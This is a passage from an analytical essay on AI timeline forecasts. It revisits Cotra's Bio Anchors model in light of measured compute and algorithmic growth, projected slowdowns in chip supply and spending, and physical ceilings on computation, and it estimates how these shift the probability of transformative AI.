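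In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended Bio Anchors to include AI that speeds up AI research, and Crox later updated this model with the same figures. A summary from Open Philanthropy illustrates effective compute by supposing that one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. If software improved threefold a year, it would be worth about 240. Crox's update moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from a more debatable assumption, that the models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This lowered the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

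### How far compute growth could fall

In the higher version of the forecast, effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, physical compute has to grow only 1.2-fold a year to meet that forecast. If algorithmic progress slows to 1.7-fold a year, the rate in Cotra's main source, physical compute has to grow 2.1-fold a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute growth needed for 3.6-fold | Compute growth needed for 2.3-fold |
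|---|---|---|
| 3.0-fold, as measured | 1.2-fold | none; compute could shrink by 23% a year |
| 1.7-fold, the rate for AlexNet | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1.3-fold, as Cotra assumed | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Slows in step with compute | 2.0-fold | 1.6-fold |

AI also has a head start on Cotra's schedule. Algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, rather than the 1.3-fold she forecast, which left effective compute in 2025 about 65 times higher than it would have been at her rate. At the 2.3-fold yearly growth she expected in effective compute, a 65-fold increase takes about five years, so growth could fall below her forecast for some time before AI fell behind her schedule.

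The threefold rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes mostly from language models, and progress on them may not reduce the compute needed for a transformative model by the same factor. Some of that progress may also come from better data, as Patel suspects, and such gains could become harder to find as good text runs short.

### Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

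The last row of the table matters most if researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms, because running fewer or smaller experiments would then slow progress. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Epoch AI goes further in *AI in 2030*, arguing that new algorithms matter mainly because they let developers make use of more compute.

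The most explicit model of this dependence is in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability it doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

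**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Y is the time horizon, A is the efficiency of algorithms, C is training compute and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute. In the second, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on experiments and on β, which represents how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The constant λ sets how much running more experiments helps.

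When experimental compute E grows steadily, the second equation implies that A eventually doubles λ/β times for each doubling of E. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of a developer's compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving how often compute doubles also halves how often the time horizon doubles.

In Alexander's figures, compute grows 3.6-fold a year, which is 1.85 doublings, and algorithms improve threefold, which is 1.58 doublings, so each doubling of compute comes with 0.86 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. At that ratio, if compute growth fell to 2.0-fold a year, algorithmic progress would fall to 1.8-fold and their product would be 3.6-fold. The last row of the table uses this calculation.

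Whitfill and his co-authors tested the first equation on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a fit with the same slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after they corrected for some models having too little training data for their size. The trend showed signs of levelling off for the largest models.

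This is reasonable evidence that more training compute lengthens the time horizon, but it does not test the second equation, in which algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues chose that single input because it was plausible and simplified the mathematics. Historical data cannot confirm the choice, since compute, spending and the number of researchers all grew quickly over the same years, and progress would have looked much the same if researchers had been the scarce input. Algorithmic progress probably depends on compute to some degree, but less than their model assumes, so compute growth could fall to somewhere between 1.2-fold and 2.0-fold before effective compute grew more slowly than 3.6-fold a year.

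### How fast compute is growing now

Current growth is above that range. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

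The stock of chips has been growing somewhat faster than quarterly sales because it still reflects the surge of 2023. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

Leading developers have outpaced both by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI still had only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory) together probably had less than half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, image and video generators, and models from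 smaller companies.

The growth of the largest training runs is harder to track because the leading developers have not disclosed how much compute they used to train the more capable models they have released since Grok 4. Those models may have used far more compute, or they may have used a similar amount with better algorithms and more reinforcement learning.

If the compute used in training runs grew at the same rate as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year with algorithmic progress unchanged, or 5.5-fold if algorithmic progress slowed correspondingly. Both rates are much lower than in the recent past but well above the forecast.

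### A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's by as much as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
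|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible and that power would probably be the tightest constraint, followed by chips.

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained. The model has to finish each batch of training data before starting the next. Within a batch, the data passes through the model's layers one after another, and each layer takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work, because the chips have to start each calculation and exchange results. Epoch AI put this minimum at about 120 microseconds per layer for chips in the same server.

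By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 700 trillion parameters needs 14,000 trillion training tokens, or about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens each. Finishing in nine months would leave only a tenth of a second for each batch, which is enough time for about 850 layers. Epoch AI expected a model of this size to have roughly that many layers, so it is about the largest that could be trained in nine months. Its training run would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

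A training run of that size would spread each layer over many servers, and the extra communication lowers the latency limit to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger batches would raise the limit, but beyond some size they barely increase what the model learns per step. Better networks or models with fewer layers would also help. Even the low end of the range is 15 times the run projected for 2030, so latency should not constrain training this decade.

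The 2024 conclusion still looks sound. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's, and training compute would have to grow threefold a year from mid-2025 to reach that level by the end of 2030. Developers would reach it in early 2029 if compute grew fivefold a year, and in early 2032 if it grew 2.5-fold.

The training run needs about 20 million H100-equivalents for five months. Epoch AI puts the largest data centre at 1.5 million in November 2026 and says the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, one site would have enough chips in early 2029, though its owner would have to give up most of the site's other work for those five months.

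The order in which the constraints will bind is less certain. In 2026 developers are short of memory and 3-nanometre wafers as well as grid connections, and chip supply may prove a tighter limit than power. The study judged power easier to expand, because many companies can build power stations and few can make advanced chips. It did not address whether anyone would pay for the training run. It expected the necessary chips and buildings to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, an extraordinary sum in 2024 but less than the AI industry's total capital spending in 2026.

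### Why growth may slow around 2030

Training compute has grown faster than chip supply partly because developers could draw on sources of growth that will run out, such as longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening. Fivefold growth would fall to 2.9-fold if it lost a third of its doublings. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

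The leading developers' share of the world's chips also limits how fast their compute can grow. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and that their compute grows a third faster than the world's total, for example fourfold a year against threefold. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

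Supply in turn depends on spending. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so fourfold annual growth in compute requires spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of world output. Companies are already near the limit of what they can fund from current income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

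Larger projects also take longer. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait for compute at each scale of investment:

| Investment in compute | Main step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre and its power plant | 2 to 3 years |
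| $30 billion | Re-equipping a chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. These delays add up because investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once. They will probably pay for one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, and each expansion takes longer than the last. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that it would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if that trend continued, but only around 2035 if lead times lengthened.

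The essay acknowledges that lead times might grow by only a few months for each tenfold increase, and that developers can sometimes beat them. xAI, for example, finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors also may not need to wait for a project to be finished. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a strong signal to keep building.

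The leading developers have not slowed down so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. This growth is evidence against an early slowdown, but it is a weak guide to the 2030s because spending that grows this fast reaches the limits sooner.

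Reaching these limits would not stop AI progress. Even if companies stopped increasing their spending, their compute would keep growing about 1.5-fold a year with chips improving at the recent rate of 1.49-fold per dollar. If algorithmic progress slowed along with compute growth, effective compute would grow 2.1-fold a year, only a little slower than Cotra's assumptions imply. However, chips may not keep improving as fast, because part of the recent gain came from lower-precision arithmetic.

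### What a slowdown does to the dates

In Bio Anchors, the chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year depends on how much effective compute grows that year. Cotra's distribution gives 90% of its probability to a range of about 22 orders of magnitude. If that probability were spread evenly, every tenfold increase in effective compute would add about 4 percentage points. At the measured growth rate, effective compute increases tenfold in a year. If it grew 2.7-fold a year instead, a tenfold increase would take more than two years, and the probability added each year would fall below 2 points.

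Some forecasts give transformative AI a higher chance per year before 2030 than after it because compute is now growing unusually fast through the range of amounts that might be needed to train it. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, growth through the rest of that range will probably be slower.

The dates can also be calculated directly for the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight. Its median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Threefold algorithmic progress each year lowers that to about 1.2 × 10³² FLOP by mid-2025, which is 250,000 times Grok 4's training compute. In the table, growth is assumed to continue at Alexander's measured rates until the start of 2027 and then change.

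| From 2027 | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Median reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 2030 |
| Runs grow as fast as chip sales | 2.5-fold | 3.0-fold | 7.5-fold | 2031 |
| The same, with algorithms slowing in step | 2.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 5.5-fold | 2032 |
| Chip factories expand at TSMC's past rate | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold | 2036 |
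| Spending stops growing | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold | 2039 |

The rough calculation with Cotra's own growth rates gave 2047 for this anchor. Because of the progress already made, the anchor would still be reached earlier than she forecast, even if a severe slowdown started next year.

These dates are probably too early. Threefold algorithmic progress a year from 2020 to 2030 compounds to a factor of about 60,000, close to the largest total improvement that Cotra allowed for any anchor. She set those limits with almost no evidence and they may be wrong, but progress may not continue at the same rate for another four years. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the dates. Slower growth in compute delays this anchor by one or two years if it matches current chip sales, and by six to nine years if chip output or spending stalls.

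On these figures, a slowdown starting in 2031 would not delay the medium-horizon median. It would delay the long-horizon anchor, at 10³⁸ FLOP, from 2034 to about 2039 if effective compute then grew 2.7-fold a year. The delay is longer if AI needs more compute, because more of the growth then has to happen at the slower rate.

Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern with time horizons. They used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. If the past trend continued, AI would complete software tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

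Those delays are larger than most in the table, partly because the model makes algorithmic progress fully dependent on compute. They are also based on one company's projections, and a competitor that kept growing would reach the milestones first. Anthropic's spending is now growing faster than OpenAI's.

### Whether AI researchers could make up for missing compute

The strongest reason to doubt these delays is that AI may begin to find better algorithms. Whitfill and his co-authors say that their model rules this out as a source of acceleration. If experimental compute is the only scarce input, a million AI researchers would find no more than a thousand human researchers do, because they would all be waiting for the same chips.

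The appendix also considers the case where research labour matters too. Suppose that labour and compute matter equally and that the earlier calibration still holds. If compute grew 1.7-fold a year while the supply of AI labour tripled, algorithms would improve 2.0-fold a year, compared with 1.6-fold if both inputs slowed. Effective compute would grow 3.4-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. If labour had more weight, or if the number and ability of AI researchers grew faster, algorithmic progress could speed up even as compute growth slowed.

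Several forecasting models include this effect. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two of them, Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later GATE model. Both divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As the automated share grows, research speeds up, so the remaining increase in effective compute takes less time. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, even with the old assumptions of slow algorithmic progress.

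Alexander reports a guess by the AI Futures team that serious self-improvement would begin once AI could complete tasks lasting from a few weeks to a few months. In Whitfill's model, AI can complete one-month tasks in 2029 if the old trend continues and in 2033 if compute growth slows. The slowdown may matter little if AI reaches the self-improvement threshold before it begins, but if AI is still just short of the threshold, the same chip shortage could delay progress by several years.

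The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The supply of AI labour is growing faster than the supply of chips because new hardware is better suited to running models. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. AI can also do original work at the highest level where a computer can check the result, as Alpöge and Claude's Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed in November 2026. Some research on algorithms comes close to this, since researchers can measure whether a change lowers a model's loss.

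But the measurement still takes compute, and much of research is choosing what to measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the organisation's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is indirect evidence, because Epoch AI mostly does research and analysis rather than developing new training methods. Still, it suggests that the best models cannot yet replace researchers in general, whatever they can do in mathematics. Alexander also thinks that self-improvement has barely begun to affect the pace of progress.

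The main open question is how well extra labour can substitute for experiments, which nobody has measured. Researchers could learn more by holding a laboratory's experimental compute fixed, adding AI workers, and seeing whether algorithms improved faster.

Success in AI would also loosen the limits on compute. Epoch AI notes that people worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year for their work. Investors who expected AI to do even a modest share of that work would have good reason to spend trillions on chips, factories and power plants, and AI might help build them faster. A lasting slowdown after 2030 is therefore most likely if AI has not changed the economy much by then.

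## Whether physical limits weaken the forecasts for the later decades

A shortage of power or chips in the 2030s that ended within a decade or two would have little effect on a forecast for 2100. A permanent halt in the growth of computing power, before it reached the amount that transformative AI requires, would do more to weaken the claim that such AI will probably arrive this century.

### Delays and ceilings

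Physical limits could delay growth in compute or stop it permanently at some level. Cotra's forecast gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, and 18% by 2036, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022). If growth in effective compute halted for five years before 2031 and then resumed at its old rate, the chance by 2036 would fall from 18% to about 10%, the original figure for 2031.

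If physical limits delayed Cotra's trends by five years, the forecast chance of transformative AI by 2100 would hardly change. Without the delay, spending on the largest training run reaches its cap around 2050, and the price of compute stops falling in the late 2070s. The delay would move these dates to about 2055 and the early 2080s. Even with a twenty-year delay, both would happen by about 2100.

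If no training run can ever exceed a certain size, AI can arrive in the model only if it needs no more compute than that, after allowing for better algorithms. The ceiling therefore permanently removes whatever probability the forecast places above it.

### Which anchors matter after 2055

At Cotra's growth rates, the largest training run of 2055 would be equivalent to nearly 10³⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is well above the medium-horizon anchor's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP but below the medians of the long-horizon and evolution anchors. The forecast gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055 and 80% by 2100, so about 30 percentage points of the probability fall between those years.

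The evolution anchor provides only about five of these percentage points, because its weight is 10% and only about half of its probability falls before 2100. The long-horizon anchor can provide at most 20, the weight Epoch AI gives it (Cotra's text has 15). So at least five must come from the upper parts of the medium-horizon and smaller anchors, whose ranges extend far above their medians, or from Cotra's gradual reduction of the probability that every anchor is too low.

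The late-century forecast would still hold without the evolution anchor. A compute ceiling low enough to rule out part of the medium-horizon anchor's range would weaken the forecast much more.

### What 10³⁵ FLOP would take

A training requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, about three times the medium-horizon median, looks physically absurd. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with that much compute would have 29,000 trillion parameters and use about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, more than 1,100 times the text on the indexed web.

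At 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 1,700 watts, including its share of the data centre's power, an H100 does 4.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. The run would use 2 × 10²³ joules, or 59 million TWh. The world will use about 33,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, and at that rate the run would use about 1,800 years' supply. Even at the chip's own 700 watts, it would use more than 700 years' supply.

But these figures assume the algorithms of 2020, and Cotra expected the requirement to halve every two to three years. The table applies two possible gains from better algorithms. One is about 4,000-fold, the result of halving the requirement every two and a half years for 30 years. The other is 100,000-fold, which is about the most that Cotra allowed for any anchor.

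| Gain from algorithms | Compute (FLOP) | Text, in indexed webs | Electricity with H100s | With chips 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁵ | 1,150 | 59 million TWh | 590,000 TWh |
| 4,000-fold | 2.4 × 10³¹ | 18 | 14,000 TWh | 140 TWh |
| 100,000-fold | 10³⁰ | 3.7 | 590 TWh | 6 TWh |

With a 4,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency and the more efficient chips, the run would need 16 GW for a year. That is the top of the range that Epoch AI and EPRI expect for the largest run of 2030. Algorithms would reach that gain in less than eight years if they kept improving threefold a year, the rate measured since 2020, but that rate may not last or may not apply to a transformative model.

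The need for text falls more slowly than the need for compute because it grows with the square root of compute. The text required would still be eighteen times what is on the web, far more than people will write. However, the medium-horizon anchor describes a model that learns from tasks lasting minutes to days and generates most of its own training tokens by attempting them. It would need an enormous number of tasks with reliable graders, and a shortage of these could hold AI back for a long time even if compute were plentiful.

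### How efficient chips could become

The brain is evidence that computation can be about 100 times as energy-efficient as it is on an H100. It runs on roughly 20 watts, and if it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. If chips' energy efficiency improved by 40% a year, the recent rate for leading AI chips, they would match the brain in about 14 years.

Silicon may not improve that far. A commenter on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* noted that the industry's roadmap had transistors shrinking until about 2028, and expected energy to become a greater concern later. The commenter added that designers could still save energy by running chips more slowly or giving them more memory per unit of processing, though slower chips mean buying more of them.

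Physics sets a much more distant limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If an arithmetic operation erases about 1,000 bits, which is a rough guess, a conventional chip can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule, 700,000 times as many as an H100. Real chips will fall well short because they also use energy to move data and switch reliably.

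This limit is a serious problem for the evolution anchor, which still requires about 10³⁶ FLOP in 2100 after all the algorithmic progress Cotra allowed for. Performing that much computation with a tenth of the world's 2030 electricity would require chips 180,000 times as efficient as an H100, which is within a factor of four of the theoretical limit. The anchor would be easier to reach if the world generated many times more electricity, or if engineers perfected reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits.

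Cotra's cap on hardware progress, 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, contains a similar assumption. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 41 million joules. Even if chips were free, they would have to be 50,000 times as energy-efficient as an H100 to perform 10²⁴ FLOP with that much electricity.

### What slower trends do to the forecast

Cotra gave a range of forecasts that she considered defensible, which Grilo and Holm set beside her best guess:

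| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | Median year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 45% | 2040 | 90% |
| Best guess | 18% | 2050 | 80% |
| Conservative | 2% | 2090 | 60% |

The conservative view removes almost nine tenths of the probability before 2036 but only a quarter of the probability before 2100. The median moves by forty years, which makes the change look larger than it is for the century as a whole.

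The conservative view reflects doubts about both the anchors and the trends. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tested the trends separately using a 2022 forecasting tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier tournaments. Their median forecasts implied that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5. Cotra's model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100 when it used their forecasts for prices, spending and algorithms but kept her anchors.

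Slower growth can therefore lower the forecast for 2100 by about 20 points, even without a hard ceiling. But the superforecasters projected growth that was too slow. Hadshar found that some of their forecasts for 2024 were already wrong in 2023, and one team had expected the largest AI experiment of 2024 to cost only $25 million.

The superforecasters also gave much lower probabilities than the model did when it was run with their own numbers. In the main part of the tournament, their median probability that economic growth would exceed 15% in a year by 2100 was 2.75%. Doubts about the supply of compute cannot explain most of that gap, so they must have doubted that enough compute would produce transformative AI, or that such AI would speed up growth so much.

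### If hardware stopped improving

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors depends mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law will continue, meaning here that the price of computing will keep falling as it long has. If it does, compute will eventually meet almost any requirement. When nostalgebraist varied how far hardware improves in Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 78% with Cotra's own assumption but only 34% if hardware never improved.

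In these numbers, the chance rises from 34% to 52% as hardware improves about 860-fold, or about six points for each tenfold improvement. That is reasonable for a forecast that spreads its probability over so many orders of magnitude. One critic who repeated the numbers misread the improvement as only sixfold, which would make the model look broken, but later corrected the error.

They can also be used to estimate the effect of a ceiling. Cotra's model allows about $2 trillion for the largest training run in 2100, so each level of hardware progress implies a maximum run size. In the table, the rows for a tenth of the world's electricity are interpolated, and the others use nostalgebraist's numbers.

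| Largest run ever possible (FLOP) | What might set the limit | Chance by 2100 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁹ | Hardware no better than in 2020 | 34% | 44 |
| 6 × 10³⁰ | H100s using a tenth of the world's 2030 electricity | 43% | 35 |
| 2 × 10³² | Hardware 860 times cheaper than in 2020 | 52% | 26 |
| 6 × 10³² | Chips 100 times as efficient as H100s, with the same electricity | 56% | 22 |
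| 2 × 10³⁴ | Hardware 86,000 times cheaper | 66% | 12 |
| 2 × 10³⁶ | Cotra's own cap on hardware | 78% | 0 |

The 860-fold improvement is roughly what Cotra could foresee. It combines a 144-fold gain from conventional progress with a sixfold gain from specialising chips for AI. The 26 points above the 860-fold row depend on improvements that nobody yet knows how to make. Cotra expected new technologies to provide them, but she described her hardware forecast as "substantially more murky" after about 2040.

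The H100 already exceeds the lowest ceiling. It costs about $8,800 a year with electricity and performs 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in that time, or nearly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That is about 30 times as many FLOP per dollar as in 2020, so if price-performance never improved beyond the H100's, the chance would be about 43%.

The chances for the lower ceilings are probably somewhat too high, because they include anchors that AI may already have passed. Grok 4's training compute, adjusted for five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, equals about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet transformative AI has not arrived. Removing that anchor would put more weight on the larger ones and make a ceiling matter slightly more.

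In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is only one of many background assumptions, like the absence of a meteor strike, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date. He also expects AI to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. This is a good defence of using the forecast for the next decade or two, but a weaker one for the rest of the century. The probability assigned to later decades covers the cases in which AI needs far more compute than Alexander expects, and hardware progress would have to last longest in those cases.

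### What decades of building can fix

Karnofsky argued that people would have strong incentives and several decades to remove limits other than compute. He is probably right about chip factories and power plants. The run in the table that uses H100s and a tenth of the world's electricity would occupy 220 million H100s for a year and draw about 380 GW. If the stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 220 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2028. Supplying the power would take about 15 years at the rate the United States added gas plants between 2000 and 2010.

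Nobody would put the world's whole supply of AI chips into one training run, so a run that large would come much later. But because it requires no new technology, a shortage of factories or power plants would only delay it.

The rising cost of chip factories may be a more lasting obstacle. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points to Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years. TSMC's Fab 18, which opened in 2020, cost $17 billion. If factory costs keep doubling at that rate and world output doubles every 25 years, one factory would cost 1% of annual world output by about 2047 and all of it by about 2080, so the trend would probably end long before then.

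A break in this trend would slow improvement in each chip, but companies could keep building factories of the last affordable kind for decades, until electricity or money ran short. More factories would not make each chip more energy-efficient, so energy efficiency is the most likely source of a real limit on total computation. That limit would still rise as the world generated more electricity.

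### The cost of simulating evolution's environment

The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a separate objection to the evolution anchor. Cotra counted the computation done by animals' nervous systems, but a developer who reran evolution would also have to simulate the world those animals lived in. Without that world, the developer could not know what the neurons should respond to. Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. A video game such as *Minecraft* takes around 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, while a realistic planet with an atmosphere could take more than any existing supercomputer provides.

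Cotra observed that running a video game takes about as much computation as running the AI that plays it. She thought it unlikely that the computation for running environments would need to grow faster than the computation for running agents.

Kokotajlo tried to put a number on the cost. Cotra's anchor has all the world's nervous systems performing 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Kokotajlo allowed another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment, an addition too small to matter in such a rough estimate, and asked what it would buy:

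1. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each square metre gets about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second.
2. A square of 10 by 10 metres gets about 10¹², roughly as much as a good graphics card provides.
3. That seemed enough for a detailed physical simulation, and the developer could save more by using a smaller planet or by concentrating the computation where the animals are.

The total depends on which animals need detailed simulation. Kokotajlo calculated that giving each of the 10²¹ nematode worms its own share of a graphics card would raise it by about seven orders of magnitude. He thought the worms mattered little and that one graphics card per human-sized animal would be a better estimate. Sempere doubted that the world divides neatly into squares, since animals and objects move between them, and noted that the computation could take too long even if the chips existed.

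A bigger gap in Kokotajlo's estimate, which another participant in the discussion pointed out, is that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress comes from neural networks and may not apply to simulating a world. The evolution anchor comes within reach around 2100 only because of this progress. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, Kokotajlo's environment takes 4 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms did not reduce this, the environment alone would take 20,000 times as much computation as the largest run affordable in 2100. Kokotajlo thought shortcuts might save six orders of magnitude, which would solve the problem, but nobody has shown that they would.

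In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to extend Sempere's criticism but found it hard to make progress. They instead estimated an upper limit on evolution's computation from the energy Earth receives from the Sun. Converting energy into computation at the human brain's rate gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and using the whole body's rate gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10⁴¹.

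The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The Earth has received more than 10³³ joules of sunlight since neurons appeared, enough for about 10⁴⁷ FLOP at the brain's efficiency of 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Their limits must therefore be based on much less energy or a much lower efficiency. They also cover only the computation done by living things, not the computation needed to simulate the rivers and weather around them.

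Sempere's objection would lower the forecast for 2100 by at most about five percentage points, the evolution anchor's entire contribution. It does more to weaken the anchor's role as a fallback. Karnofsky had argued that even someone who thought human reasoning was unique should expect a rerun of evolution to rediscover it. That argument no longer offers reassurance if simulating the environment takes a lot of computation or chips cannot become efficient enough.

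### Bounds instead of dates

Karnofsky reports that Cotra thought her estimates were likely too conservative more than 50 years out, because researchers would probably have found a different route to transformative AI by then.

A ceiling on compute weakens the argument from new methods less than it weakens Cotra's anchors. A new method that needed only 10²⁹ FLOP would still work even if no one could ever exceed 10³² FLOP. But Cotra never estimated how likely such a discovery was, so it can't simply be assumed to offset the probability that a ceiling removes from the forecasts. A ceiling would also slow the discovery of new methods if it limited the experiments researchers could run.

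Karnofsky's own forecast leaves more room for physical limits than the model does. He used the anchors to set bounds on the date instead of pinpointing it. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at two in three, below the model's 80%, partly because he thought such a striking claim carried a burden of proof. He could sympathise with estimates as low as one in three or as high as 90%.

Cotra's model gives a chance of almost exactly two in three with a ceiling of 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and one in three if hardware never improves on 2020. Every ceiling in the table therefore leaves the chance within the range Karnofsky considered reasonable. However, he did not choose that range with ceilings in mind, and it also has to cover obstacles such as missing training environments, or tasks that AI cannot learn from any amount of trial and error. A ceiling near 10³² FLOP would by itself lower the chance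 by much of the amount he had allowed for all obstacles combined.
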